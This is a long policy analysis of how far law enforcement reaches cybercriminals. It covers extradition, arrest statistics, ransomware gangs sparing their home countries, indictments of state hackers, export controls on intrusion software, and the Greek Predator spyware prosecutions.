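The United States has no extradition treaty with Russia, China, Iran or North Korea. A state can sometimes hand over a suspect without a bilateral treaty, by using a multilateral convention or expelling a foreigner. Ukraine has no bilateral extradition treaty with the United States either, but Muncaster (2026) reports in *Hacker Extradited from Ukraine Pleads Guilty to Ryuk Ransomware Charge* that it extradited an Armenian who has since pleaded guilty to his part in the Ryuk ransomware attacks. Ukraine's constitution would have protected him from extradition if he had been a Ukrainian citizen.

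Many states, including some of America's closest allies, refuse to extradite their own citizens. Germany extradites Germans only to other EU countries and international courts. But a German who hacks an American hospital from Berlin has also broken German law, and German prosecutors can try the case with evidence from the FBI. Russia's constitution also bans extraditing citizens, and there the ban usually prevents a trial, because Russian prosecutors rarely act for American victims.

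Double criminality has become less of an obstacle as more countries have passed computer crime laws. In 2000 a student in the Philippines released the ILOVEYOU worm, which infected millions of computers. The country then had no law against spreading malware, so he could be neither tried nor extradited.

Courts in friendly countries can also refuse or delay extradition. In September 2025, England's High Court quashed the government's decision to extradite an autistic man accused of cybercrime to the United States, according to *Competing extradition requests* (2025) by Garden Court Chambers, where one of his barristers works. Portugal had also requested his extradition, and more than three years had passed since his arrest.

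When suspects live in a safe haven, police often wait for them to travel abroad. Prosecutors may keep the indictment secret to avoid warning them. In 2014 the Maldives, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, handed over Roman Seleznev, a Russian credit card thief on holiday there. An American court later sentenced him to 27 years in prison. Deniss Zolotarjovs lived in Moscow and worked for former leaders of the Conti ransomware gang, but he is Latvian and was in Georgia when police arrested him in 2023. He was sentenced to 102 months, according to CyberScoop's *Latvian national sentenced for ransomware attacks run by former Conti leaders*. Polish police caught Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian member of the REvil ransomware gang, at the border in 2021. He was sentenced to 13 years and seven months, according to the US Department of Justice's *Sodinokibi/REvil Affiliate Sentenced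 for Role in $700M Ransomware Scheme*.

Suspects therefore do risk arrest abroad, but they can reduce that risk by staying at home. For a young hacker with money to spend, permanently giving up holidays outside Russia and a few friendly states is a kind of punishment, though much milder than prison.

### How many incidents lead to an arrest

The best-known American estimate is that 0.3% of reported cyber incidents lead to an arrest. Eoyang, Peters and colleagues calculated it in *To Catch a Hacker* by dividing roughly 900 arrests in 2016 by the 298,728 complaints the FBI's internet crime centre received that year. The arrests comprised 581 by state and local police, 251 by the Secret Service and an assumed number by the FBI, which had stopped publishing its own figure. If only about one victim in six reports the crime, the rate falls to 0.05%. By comparison, American police cleared about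 18% of property crimes and 46% of violent crimes.

The complaints and arrests used to calculate this rate don't match well, because the complaints include many kinds of online fraud, while most of the arrests were for hacking. Counting only the 193,700 complaints that the researchers thought could be serious breaches or attempts would raise the rate to nearly 0.5%.

British figures are newer and cover a narrower set of crimes. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* reports that victims reported 55,576 computer misuse offences in the year to March 2025. The national fraud bureau passed 2,202 of them to local police forces, and 61 cases ended in a charge or summons. The charge rate was therefore about 0.11% of reports, compared with 6.3% for crimes such as theft and violence. It is approximate because some of the 61 cases began in earlier years. The rate a year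 earlier was 0.36%. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) omits computer misuse because police are moving to a new reporting system.

Of the 4,667 computer misuse cases that police closed in the year to March 2025, 68% ended without a suspect. In another 916, police had a suspect but lacked enough evidence or the victim's support. That is 15 times the number of charges, so identifying a suspect often doesn't lead to prosecution. A supplier's logs could help police identify and prosecute offenders if the logs record both who the customer is and what the customer did.

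The count of 61 is probably too low, since agencies other than local police also bring cases. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025) gives 197 computer misuse offences reaching a first court hearing in the same year, though one defendant may account for several. But many victims never report the crime. A household survey by the Office for National Statistics estimated 692,000 computer misuse incidents, excluding those against businesses. The Register (2019) found that only nine of the 45 people convicted in 2018 went into custody.

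These per-incident rates understate a prolific offender's risk of arrest, because the risk adds up over repeated offences. If 1,000 offenders commit 100 incidents each and police arrest 300 of them once each, the rate is only 0.3 arrests per 100 incidents, but 30% of the offenders have been arrested. Vasinskyi carried out more than 2,500 attacks but appears in the statistics as one arrest.

The number of serious cases is still small. The US Justice Department's computer crime section won just over 180 convictions between 2020 and October 2025, or about 30 a year. INTERPOL's *45,000 malicious IP addresses taken down in international cyber operation* (2026) describes a six-month operation in which police in 72 countries and territories made 94 arrests. The Hacker News' *One view on the scattered fight against cybercrime* (2026) presents Orange Cyberdefense's dataset of 418 enforcement actions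 that authorities around the world announced between 2021 and mid-2025. The company found more announcements every year, but thinks this is partly because authorities have become more willing to publicise cases.

Cases also take years. Lytvynenko was sentenced five years after joining Conti. Artem Stryzhak, another Ukrainian, took part in ransomware attacks between mid-2018 and late 2021 and was sentenced to 70 months in prison in October 2026, according to *Prolific Hive and Nefilim ransomware affiliate sentenced to 70 months in prison* (Kapko, 2026). He was arrested in Spain. The United States is still offering an $11 million reward for an alleged accomplice, according to *Ukrainian ransomware hacker sentenced, $11 million reward offered for co-conspirator* (Pogorelec, 2026).

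### Where cybercriminals live

Internet addresses don't reliably show where offenders live. *Exploring the global geography of cybercrime and its driving forces* maps the addresses involved in cybercrime and finds that most are in high-income regions, especially North America and Europe. Police there can seize a server even when its user is in Russia, which helps explain why they take down so much infrastructure but arrest so few people.

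Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index*, asked experts instead. In 2021, 92 investigators and intelligence specialists named up to five leading source countries for each of five types of profit-driven cybercrime. They rated each country's offenders from 1 to 10 for impact, professionalism and technical skill. A country's score for one type of crime is

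average rating × share of experts who named it × 10

so the maximum is 100. Russia led the overall index with 58.4, followed by Ukraine (36.4), China (27.9), the United States (25.0), Nigeria (21.3) and Romania (14.8).

The published scores give a rough idea of how much of the problem comes from safe havens. Five of the top 15 countries (Russia, China, North Korea, Iran and Belarus) have no extradition treaty with the United States and seldom help its police. Their share of the top 15's combined score varies widely by type of crime.

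| Type of cybercrime | Share of the top 15's score in the five countries |
|---|---|
| Attacks and extortion, including ransomware | 58% |
| Technical products and services, such as malware | 52% |
| All five types | 45% |
| Scams | 22% |

Safe havens thus matter most for the crimes in which hacking tools are most useful. The index measures reputation among experts, three-quarters of whom came from Europe or North America, so the shares are not proportions of offenders or losses. The shares also depend on whether Ukraine, which protects its citizens from extradition but has arrested ransomware suspects itself, counts as a safe haven. Including it would raise the first figure from 58% to 78%.

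Even so, the law can reach a large minority of offenders. The United States ranks fourth and Britain eighth, and in these countries the obstacles to arrest are detection, evidence and police time, not extradition. Bruce and colleagues say that officials in some of the leading countries may protect criminals, so an offender's safety from arrest can depend on connections as well as the law.

### Why gangs spare victims at home

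Many Russian-speaking ransomware gangs refuse to attack Russia and its neighbours. DarkSide, the gang behind the 2021 attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline in the United States, used malware that checked a computer's language settings and stopped if it found Russian or certain other regional languages. This looks like a natural test of deterrence, because the same people use the same tools only against targets in countries where the local police can't arrest them.

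Profit explains part of the pattern, since American and western European companies are richer and more likely to carry insurance against ransomware. But a gang that merely preferred rich victims wouldn't need a rule against attacking poor ones, let alone code that abandons a successful infection. The precaution makes sense if even an accidental attack on a Russian company could get the gang into trouble.

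Loyalty is harder to rule out as a reason for sparing former Soviet countries. LockBit forbade its affiliates, the hackers who carried out attacks with its software, to attack these countries, and explained that most of its developers and partners had grown up in the Soviet Union. The ban also covered Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, EU members whose police work closely with the FBI. Fear of the Russian police can't explain why they were included, but sentiment or an old habit of the criminal forums could.

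It is also hard to tell whether a gang spares Russians because it fears arrest or because it has an understanding with the authorities. Russian officials may tolerate hackers as long as no Russian complains, in which case the gang is complying with that arrangement. It is still responding to legal reach, since it would face arrest for breaking the arrangement.

The groups that do attack Russian organisations provide some further evidence. In 2022, hackers who opposed the invasion of Ukraine used Conti's leaked code against Russian organisations. They were outside Russia's reach and willing to attack it, though they also had a political motive. OldGremlin, a Russian-speaking gang, has extorted Russian companies for years, so the local police don't deter everyone.

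On balance, the avoidance is decent evidence that professional criminals take account of who can arrest them. But the police they fear are Russian, so it is weak evidence that an American threat would restrain them. The avoidance also only displaces attacks to other countries, without reducing their number.

### Charging state hackers

Since 2014 the United States has indicted dozens of people for hacking on behalf of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Few have appeared in court. Prosecutors usually have aims other than a trial, such as putting evidence on the public record, supporting sanctions and exposing the hackers' methods.

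The best evidence that indictments deter comes from the first of these cases. In May 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with stealing secrets from American companies. The security firm FireEye later reported that successful intrusions by groups it linked to China had been falling since mid-2014. In September 2015 China's president, Xi Jinping, promised not to support the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The timing is consistent with deterrence, but Xi was also reorganising the army, and the United States was threatening sanctions. By 2018 American prosecutors were charging hackers who they said worked with China's civilian intelligence service, so some of the hacking may have moved there from the army.

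Indictments can disrupt operations even if they deter nobody. They often describe malware, email accounts and front companies in enough detail for victims to search their own networks, and the hackers have to replace what they have lost. Indictments also make travel riskier, especially for contractors, who may want an ordinary career later. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei at a Milan airport. American prosecutors accuse him of stealing COVID-19 research for Chinese state security while working for a private company.

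Criminal charges did not deter Russian military intelligence, however. In July 2018 the United States indicted officers of its Unit 74455 for interfering in the 2016 presidential election. Western governments blamed the same unit for a large attack on Georgian websites in October 2019. American prosecutors charged six of its officers in 2020, and in April 2022 the unit tried to cut off electricity in part of Ukraine. North Korea's hackers were not deterred either. Prosecutors charged one in 2018 and two more in 2021, and the FBI held North Korea responsible for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

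These units might have done even more without the indictments, but nothing in their behaviour suggests it. Indictments probably cause state hackers to lose some tools and deter a few contractors, but officers with salaries, pensions and orders to follow lose little by avoiding countries where they could be arrested.

### What makes a jurisdiction prosecutable

A supplier that wants to serve only people the law can reach would do better to ask whether any country, including its own, would put a particular customer on trial. A list of countries that have extradition treaties with its own is a less reliable guide. Germany has a treaty with the United States but won't extradite its own citizens there, though it will readily prosecute them itself. Ukraine has extradited a foreigner to the United States without a bilateral treaty.

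Whether an offender can be arrested depends on the offence and on where the victim is. A customer who hacks a hospital has committed a serious crime almost everywhere, but one who lends a licensed copy to a friend may only have broken a contract, and no state extradites people for that. Russian police might pursue a hacker for robbing a bank in Moscow but ignore the same attack on a bank in Chicago.

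An offender's risk of arrest can change within weeks for political reasons. In January 2022, Russia's security service arrested 14 suspected members of REvil after American requests. Russia invaded Ukraine in February, and its cooperation with the United States soon collapsed. Governments can also release offenders early. Seleznev, sentenced to 27 years, went home in a prisoner exchange in August 2024, ten years after his arrest.

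People can also move into or out of the law's reach. The war brought Lytvynenko within reach of American prosecutors, and a verified customer in Rotterdam can fly to a safe haven. A check at the time of sale can't anticipate this, but a supplier that runs the tool on its own servers can cut off a customer who logs in from there.

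## Export licences for intrusion software

A supplier that vets its own customers can ignore its doubts and make the sale. Export licensing lets a government official forbid the sale, and it directs the threat of punishment at the seller instead of the buyer. The buyer of spyware is usually a foreign police force or secret service, which no court is likely to punish. The seller has a registered office, named directors and a bank account in the country that issues the licence, so most of the chain of legal reach holds for the seller. The fourth link, the state's willingness to act, is doubtful because a government may want its companies' sales to go ahead for the sake of jobs or diplomatic favours.

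### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls on conventional weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It dates from 1996 and replaced COCOM, the committee through which Western states had kept technology from the Soviet bloc. Unlike COCOM members, Wassenaar members can't block one another's sales (Ruohonen and Kimppa 2019, *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*).

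The members agree by consensus on a munitions list and a dual-use list. A listing has no legal force until a state writes it into national law, and each state then decides which licences to grant and whom to prosecute. In the EU, a regulation makes the dual-use list binding on every member state, though national authorities still handle the applications. The United States usually reviews each change and asks its industry for comments before adopting it. Members tell each other when they refuse a dual-use licence for a country outside the arrangement, but another member may still approve the same sale.

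Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but China and Israel don't. Israel is one of at least 22 states outside both Wassenaar and the EU that still apply one of the two dual-use lists, according to Bromley and Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber* (2026), written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The lists are also hard to change because changes require consensus. SIPRI reports that Russia has vetoed several additions since its war with Ukraine began to affect the arrangement, and that a growing number of states have responded by adopting their own controls.

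### Licensing encryption in the 1990s

Governments had tried to license software before. For much of the 20th century the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon, and in the early 1990s American companies could easily export mass-market programs only if their encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher broke one in about eight days, mostly with idle workstations.

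Foreign customers who wanted strong encryption could get it elsewhere. PGP, an encryption program that the American Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, soon spread around the world. The US government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters exported a later version legally by printing the source code as a book, which volunteers abroad scanned.

Wassenaar's members agreed in 1998 to control strong encryption, but Ruohonen and Kimppa recount that the EU abolished controls on trade between its members in 2000, and that the United States then relaxed its rules for the EU and several other countries. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted weak "export-grade" keys, which let attackers break connections that should have been secure.

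Encryption is an imperfect comparison for spyware. Every bank and online shop needed strong encryption, so licensing its export burdened a large part of the economy, while few organisations have a legitimate use for software that takes over other people's phones. But in both cases, governments that license exports still have to deal with free copies on the internet and suppliers in other countries.

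### The Arab Spring and the 2013 controls

During the uprisings of 2011, evidence emerged that Western companies had equipped the governments the protesters were fighting with surveillance technology. Egyptians who entered the offices of the state security service found an offer from Gamma International for its FinFisher spyware. The French company Amesys had sold Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya a system for monitoring internet traffic. *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) describes how these disclosures, and others about the Italian company Hacking Team, led to a human rights campaign for export restrictions.

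Britain found it could already restrict FinFisher under the old encryption rules. In 2012 it told Gamma that one of the system's main components needed a licence because it contained controlled encryption. That was a weak basis for policy, since the encryption had little to do with the harm.

In December 2013, Wassenaar's members adopted French and British proposals to add two kinds of surveillance technology to the dual-use list. One entry covers systems that monitor the traffic of a whole national or regional network, and it caused little argument. The other covers tools for intrusion software and was far more controversial.

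### What needs a licence

The text first defines intrusion software and then controls other things that relate to it. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, partly blames this separation for the confusion that followed. Under the definition, given in full by Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin (2019), in *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*, a program is intrusion software if it meets two conditions:

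1. Its makers specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat the protective measures of a computer or other network-capable device.
2. It extracts or alters data, or it changes how another program runs so that the device carries out instructions from outside.

Most exploits meet both conditions, and so does the agent that a spyware system hides on a victim's phone. Yet the list doesn't control intrusion software itself. If it did, anyone who carried an infected laptop across a border might be breaking the law. Instead, it covers:

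- systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software;
- software specially designed to develop or produce those items;
- "technology", meaning technical know-how, for developing intrusion software or for developing, producing or using the systems around it.

Governments disagree about whether the 2013 entries cover exploits. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports, says in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) that an unpublished, working exploit is not a controlled cybersecurity item, although a military one may need a licence under separate arms export rules. Bromley and Brockmann report that some other governments do apply the entries to exploits. A company that develops exploits for governments told Bromley and Brockmann that the controls cover its exports.

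Three examples show how the American version of the text works.

Suppose an American company sells a spyware suite to the police in Vietnam. The suite has a program that builds an agent for each target's phone, a server that delivers it, and a console officers use to operate it. These parts generate, deliver and command intrusion software, so the company needs a licence for all of them. It wouldn't need one for the agent alone, but the agent is of little use without the rest. If the suite meets the definition in the older American rules on surreptitious listening, those rules take priority and require a licence for every country.

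Commercial penetration-testing tools often do much the same things as intrusion software. But most of them also encrypt their traffic or crack passwords, which puts them under the existing encryption controls in the United States. The new entries for intrusion software apply mainly to versions without usable encryption and to parts of the source code. A tool that its developer has published, such as the free edition of Metasploit, needs no licence. A tester also needs no licence to run a tool on a server in the United States to probe a client's network abroad, because the Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't regard that as an export.

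A researcher in Boston who finds a flaw in a German company's software can email the company an exploit and an explanation of how it works without a licence. The controls don't cover the exploit, and an exemption covers the explanation because she is sending it to the people who can fix the flaw. If she sent an unpublished explanation to a friend in China who had no part in fixing the flaw, she might need a licence, even though the American control entries would not require one for the exploit alone.

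### The American proposal and its withdrawal

The researcher in Boston is exempt because of a dispute over the first American attempt to adopt the controls. In May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* proposed adding the 2013 text to US law. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the Bureau would normally have refused licences for products that had or supported zero-day exploits.

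The proposal drew almost 300 comments. Lichtenbaum and colleagues describe the commenters' main worries. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign product might have to wait for a licence before warning its maker, and the victim of an attack might need one to let a foreign specialist examine an infected machine. Some feared that the wording would also cover general programming environments and self-updating antivirus programs. The Bureau published answers to 32 questions, but these provoked further objections.

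Human rights groups objected too, though many had wanted controls on spyware. In joint comments with other organisations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015) asked for broad permission for non-governmental users and a licensing process aimed at human rights abuses. It wanted the control on know-how for developing intrusion software to cover only transfers to governments and transfers for military or police purposes.

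On 1 March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told industry groups that the United States would not adopt the intrusion software controls and would ask Wassenaar to delete them. The other members didn't agree to that, but in December 2017 they accepted three amendments, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) sets out:

- The phrase "command and control" replaced vaguer wording about operating intrusion software and communicating with it.
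- The control on know-how no longer applied to vulnerability disclosure or to cyber incident response.
- The software control no longer applied to products that only deliver updates authorised by the owner or administrator of the system.

The first exemption covers reporting a flaw to people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. The second covers exchanging necessary information with people responsible for dealing with an attack. The United States adopted the amended controls in an interim rule in October 2021. They took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after Wassenaar's original decision, and the Bureau finished revising the rule that May.

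### How the US rule sorts buyers

The American rule requires a licence for nearly every destination, but an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) lifts the requirement for most buyers. Whether the exception applies depends on the buyer's country and on whether the buyer is part of a government. The table summarises the Code of Federal Regulations' *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* as it stood in August 2026.

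| Buyer's country | Private buyer | Government buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism or embargo list (such as Iran and Cuba) | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| National security concern or arms embargo (such as China and Vietnam) | Licence needed, with exceptions | Licence needed, with very few exceptions |
| Only nuclear, chemical, biological or missile concerns (such as Israel and Taiwan) | No licence | Licence needed, with a few exceptions |
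| Most other countries (such as Germany and Japan) | No licence | No licence |

An export to a private buyer in a country such as China or Vietnam needs no licence if the buyer is a bank, an insurer, a hospital or the subsidiary of an American company, or if the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. The few exceptions for governments mostly allow exports to official incident response teams and investigators in places such as Israel and Taiwan, so that they can deal with attacks.

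"Government" here includes anyone acting on a government's behalf, and utilities in which a government holds at least 25% of the voting shares. In every country, the exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without the system owner's permission. The Bureau added the same condition to its exception for encryption products in 2022, because sellers could otherwise have avoided the condition by adding encryption to their tools.

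These categories are based on Washington's distrust of particular governments. That is sensible for a state that fears espionage and military use, but the categories were never meant to identify customers whom American prosecutors could arrest. A private security firm in Indonesia, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, can buy without a licence. The Israeli police need a licence even though Israel has such a treaty. The condition about knowledge comes closest to dealing with ordinary crime, and it depends on the exporter noticing that something is wrong.

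The rule also has a gap for tools that customers use over the internet. Bromley and Brockmann found that states disagree about whether giving a foreign customer access to software on a server counts as an export if the customer never downloads it. The issue became more pressing in June 2026, when the US government used a licence order to stop foreign access to two Anthropic models.

### The effect on security research

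The officials who drafted the 2013 controls thought critics had misunderstood the controls. Experts involved in the negotiations told the law and policy website Just Security that they wanted to curb trade in the systems that spread and operate intrusion software, not in researchers' exploits. *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, by the campaign group Privacy International, reports a similar assurance from officials who had worked on the text.

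But an official's good intentions don't protect a researcher from a prosecutor who reads the text differently. Privacy International was right to remain worried about the control on know-how for developing intrusion software, because researchers explain exploits every day, and explaining an exploit means explaining how to develop such software. The critics were therefore right about the original text, though they sometimes wrote as if it controlled exploits themselves.

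The controls have clearly changed at least one company's behaviour. In 2015 HP pulled out of Mobile Pwn2Own, a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that it had sponsored, because its lawyers were unsure how Japan's version of the controls would apply to the exploits. The contest returned to Tokyo the next year with a different sponsor, before the Wassenaar countries agreed to the exemptions, so the legal obstacle could be overcome. But an independent researcher who can't pay lawyers to work through such rules, as a large company can, may keep quiet about a flaw.

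The controls may have discouraged some security research, but they probably didn't cripple it in the way some had feared. The EU applied the 2013 text from the end of 2014, so its researchers worked for at least three years without the exemptions, and European security research did not collapse. This is only a rough test, because authorities may have chosen not to enforce the rules against researchers, and nobody seems to have counted the bug reports that people delayed or never sent.

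The amendments removed the worst of the problem. The 2021 interim rule attracted only 12 comments, compared with almost 300 in 2015, though the comment period was somewhat shorter. One company still objected that it would have to ask foreign researchers about their government connections before talking to them. The Bureau accepted in the Federal Register (2022) that exporters would sometimes have to do this, but kept the requirement because people working for a distrusted government could otherwise get the tools on its behalf.

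Penetration testers often develop an exploit to test one client's defences, without reporting a flaw to the software's maker. Companies told Bromley and Brockmann that they still don't know how the controls apply to this work. Only Britain has published guidance specifically on the intrusion software entries, and it did so in 2015.

### The EU's human rights test

The EU rewrote its export rules in 2021, partly to deal with surveillance technology. The new regulation copies the Wassenaar entries and adds a "catch-all" control in Article 5. This control covers unlisted technology specially designed for covert surveillance if it may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. A national authority can require a licence by notifying the exporter, and an exporter that knows of such a use must notify the authority.

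Officials must also refuse a licence for exports to armies, police forces and similar bodies if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the product to commit or facilitate internal repression or other serious human rights violations. This test is much closer to the concerns of 2011 than the American exception is. A police force in a friendly country could fail the test but might not need a licence at all under ACE.

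The regulation doesn't require the test when the buyer is a private company, even one that develops spyware or operates it for a state. Refusals can also be hard to defend in court, and exporters have challenged them in Germany and in Switzerland, which has its own similar rule. It is fairly easy to explain to a judge how a machine gun was used in a massacre, but spyware may only have revealed where a dissident was before someone else arrested and tortured him. The word "facilitate" helps officials because they don't have to prove that the software would directly cause the abuse.

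The state has limited control over how intrusion software is used after it is sold. It can require an end-user certificate, in which the buyer promises not to resell the product or use it for other purposes. Bromley and Brockmann found no standard EU certificate for hacking tools, though one government was considering suitable wording. They suggest following up by monitoring the press, asking embassies to collect reports, and requiring the exporter to report suspected misuse. For spyware, these checks depend on someone discovering software designed to stay hidden.

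As of early 2026, there were no reports of any member state using Article 5 to demand a licence, or of any company notifying the authorities under it. Bromley and Brockmann think its narrow wording may be one reason. Britain's equivalent is broader in one respect, since it covers any unlisted item that may be intended for the police, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country. Britain added China to the countries it covers in 2022. A British official said the government had used this control on several kinds of surveillance technology.

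### Israel's shorter list of countries

Israel matters more in this market than most Wassenaar members do, because NSO Group and many of its competitors started there. Israel's Defence Ministry licenses their exports under Israeli law. Korzak notes that Israel has generally adopted controls like Wassenaar's, but that its rules on intrusion software are less stringent than those Wassenaar members agreed in 2013.

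In November 2021, the Israeli press reported that the ministry had cut the number of countries open to cyber exports from 102 to 37. The shorter list consisted largely of democracies and left out Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Morocco and Mexico, among others. These figures come from a document that journalists obtained, so they are less certain than a published regulation would be. In December the ministry also tightened the declaration that foreign governments must sign, narrowing its definitions of the terrorism and serious crime that would justify using the tools.

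The timing suggests that diplomatic pressure mattered more than a new assessment of the buyers. An international group of newspapers had published its investigation of Pegasus in July, and the United States had put NSO on a trade blacklist in early November. Human rights groups had documented abuses in several of the excluded countries years earlier, while Israel was still approving sales to them. A government that licenses spyware can therefore cut off dozens of buyers within weeks, but it can also leave them on the list for years.

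### What licensing has prevented

The number of countries on a list doesn't show how many sales stopped, and the available licence figures are poor. In 2017 a group of European newspapers found that the EU governments willing to answer had approved more than 300 applications to export surveillance technology since 2014 and refused 14, a refusal rate of about 4%. These figures cover intrusion software together with other equipment, such as devices that intercept mobile phone calls.

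Official reporting has improved since then, but not enough. In 2025 the EU published data on licences issued and refused for cyber-surveillance products in 2022 and 2023. Only 14 of the 27 member states supplied figures, and the tables don't show which state approved a sale to which country, or what the product was for. Human Rights Watch (2026) also criticises the European Commission and member states for using overly broad grounds, such as trade secrets and national security, to withhold information. Switzerland and Britain publish more detail, and the Swiss data include refusals.

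American figures for the rule's likely burden are forecasts. In 2021 the Bureau expected 170 extra licence applications a year, based on 120 shipments from existing trade data and an estimated 50 under the new entries. At about half an hour each, the paperwork would cost exporters $2,520 a year. One commenter called this a gross underestimate because companies would also have to work out whether the rule applied to them, but nobody offered a better figure. The forecast implies that the rule affects few sales, but it doesn't show whether the Bureau refuses the dangerous ones.

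Even a complete count of refusals would be hard to interpret, because the same refusal rate can occur whether licensing has a large effect or none. Suppose companies would like to make 100 sales. They don't apply for 30 of them because they expect a refusal, and the state approves all but four of the 70 applications they do make. The refusal rate is under 6%, but licensing has stopped 34 sales by these companies. If all 34 buyers then find a supplier in another country, licensing has moved the business without reducing the number of governments that have spyware.

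Individual cases show how licensing can fail to prevent misuse. The Israeli Defence Ministry approved NSO's exports of Pegasus, including sales to governments that used it against journalists. In 2015 Italy gave Hacking Team a general licence covering many countries, and withdrew it a year later after leaked documents exposed the company's customers. Greece acknowledged in 2022 that it had licensed the sale of Predator, another spyware system, to Madagascar. In such cases the authority either didn't foresee the risk or accepted it. These failures are weak evidence of how well licensing usually works, because journalists investigate abuses and rarely hear about sales that officials refused.

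Some evidence also suggests that sellers have reason to fear export law. German prosecutors investigated FinFisher over unlicensed exports. The business became insolvent in 2022, and in 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers over a sale to Turkey. In 2021 three former American intelligence operatives who had worked on hacking operations for the United Arab Emirates agreed to pay almost $1.7 million to settle charges that included breaches of arms export law. These people lived in or had ties to countries able and willing to prosecute them. But two cases are too few to show how much other sellers changed their behaviour.

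Some companies can avoid a strict licensing authority by moving. Korzak writes that this is easy and mentions the term "jurisdictional arbitrage" for it, but she names no company that did it. Intellexa, the group behind Predator, is a plausible example, since a former Israeli intelligence officer founded it and ran it from Cyprus and then Greece. The business was still subject to licensing there, because both countries apply EU controls, but the decisions were made by authorities that approved some of its sales rather than by the Israeli ministry.

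Other companies closed. QuaDream, an Israeli spyware maker, reportedly shut down in 2023, days after researchers published an analysis of its product. The loss of potential customers in 2021, the publicity and investors' growing reluctance may each have weakened it, and one closure isn't enough evidence to separate their effects.

Some parts of the system have probably had little effect. A catch-all control that no authority is known to have used is unlikely to have blocked many sales, although a few exporters may have dropped deals to avoid it. Licensing also does little to stop criminals, who use published tools that are exempt or cracked copies that cross borders without a licence. The effect of the Wassenaar entries, the American rule and Israel's shorter list on government buyers is unknown.

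Researchers could narrow that uncertainty by treating Israel's November 2021 export restrictions as a natural experiment. If the press figures are right, 65 countries lost access at about the same time while 37 kept it. Organisations such as Citizen Lab, which finds traces of spyware on victims' phones, could compare the number of new infections by governments in each group before and after the change. The American blacklisting of NSO and better phone security would have affected both groups, so a much larger fall in the excluded countries would suggest that licensing reduced spyware use. The count would have to include Predator and other products from outside Israel, because a fall in Pegasus infections alone could mean only that the excluded governments had switched suppliers.

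## Spyware makers and the governments that buy from them

A spyware company usually knows who its customers are, because it negotiates with them for months, installs equipment in their offices and trains their staff. An identity check would add little to what it knows. Yet officials who misuse spyware almost never go to prison, because they work for the state that controls the police, the files and the rules on secrecy. Victims, technology companies and prosecutors have therefore mostly pursued the sellers.

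### How the market is organised

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, mapped the industry in *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024), using public records. It counted 435 companies and people in 42 countries between 1992 and 2023. Only 49 were vendors, which sell finished spyware. The rest included subsidiaries, holding companies, suppliers, sales partners and 95 investors. A 2025 update raised the total to 561 in 46 countries.

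A spyware vendor split across several companies is harder to reach than a single company would be. It may keep its developers in one country, its sales office in another and its owners in a third. When the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Intellexa, the group behind Predator, it had to list companies in Greece, Ireland, North Macedonia and Hungary. Some vendors also sell through intermediaries. The vendor can then claim not to know who the final user is, and the agency that uses the spyware can truthfully deny having bought it from the vendor.

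### The Greek Predator case

In March 2022 Thanasis Koukakis, a financial journalist who had covered corruption in Greek banking, discovered that someone had infected his phone with Predator. Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026) reports that the National Intelligence Service (EYP) had also wiretapped him. Four months later Nikos Androulakis, the leader of the opposition party PASOK, learned that he had been a Predator target while a member of the European Parliament.

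ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026) reports 87 targets, including the editor of Greece's top newspaper. Citizen Lab's *Intellexa Founder, Three Others Sentenced to 8 Years in Prison* (2026) puts the number above 90. The head of EYP, Greece's intelligence service, and a senior aide to the prime minister lost their posts.

On 26 February 2026 a misdemeanour court in Athens convicted four people, none of them an official:

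- Tal Dilian, Intellexa's founder and a former commander in Israeli military intelligence;
- Sara Hamou, his ex-wife and business partner, a specialist in offshore companies;
- Felix Bitzios, a former deputy administrator and shareholder of Intellexa;
- Yiannis Lavranos, a businessman whom EDRi's *Predatorgate* links to Krikel, the company that bought the spyware.

Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026) lists the offences as unlawfully accessing information systems, violating communications privacy and interfering with personal data systems. These are hacking and wiretapping offences, so the court held the sellers responsible for the intrusions into the phones, and an export licence would not have been a defence.

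Each defendant received a sentence of 126 years and eight months but can serve at most eight years, Maltezou and Souliotis reported for Reuters. Only the eight years should matter to a seller weighing the risk, and even those are uncertain. The court suspended the sentences, and the four remained free pending an appeal, according to Courthouse News Service's *Athens court convicts four over Greece spyware saga*. The appeal trial is expected to start on 11 December 2026 (Δούνης, 2026, *Στο αρχείο και πάλι η υπόθεση των υποκλοπών από τον εισαγγελέα*). All four deny the charges, and Dilian told ICIJ that he rejected any attempt to make his business a "scapegoat".

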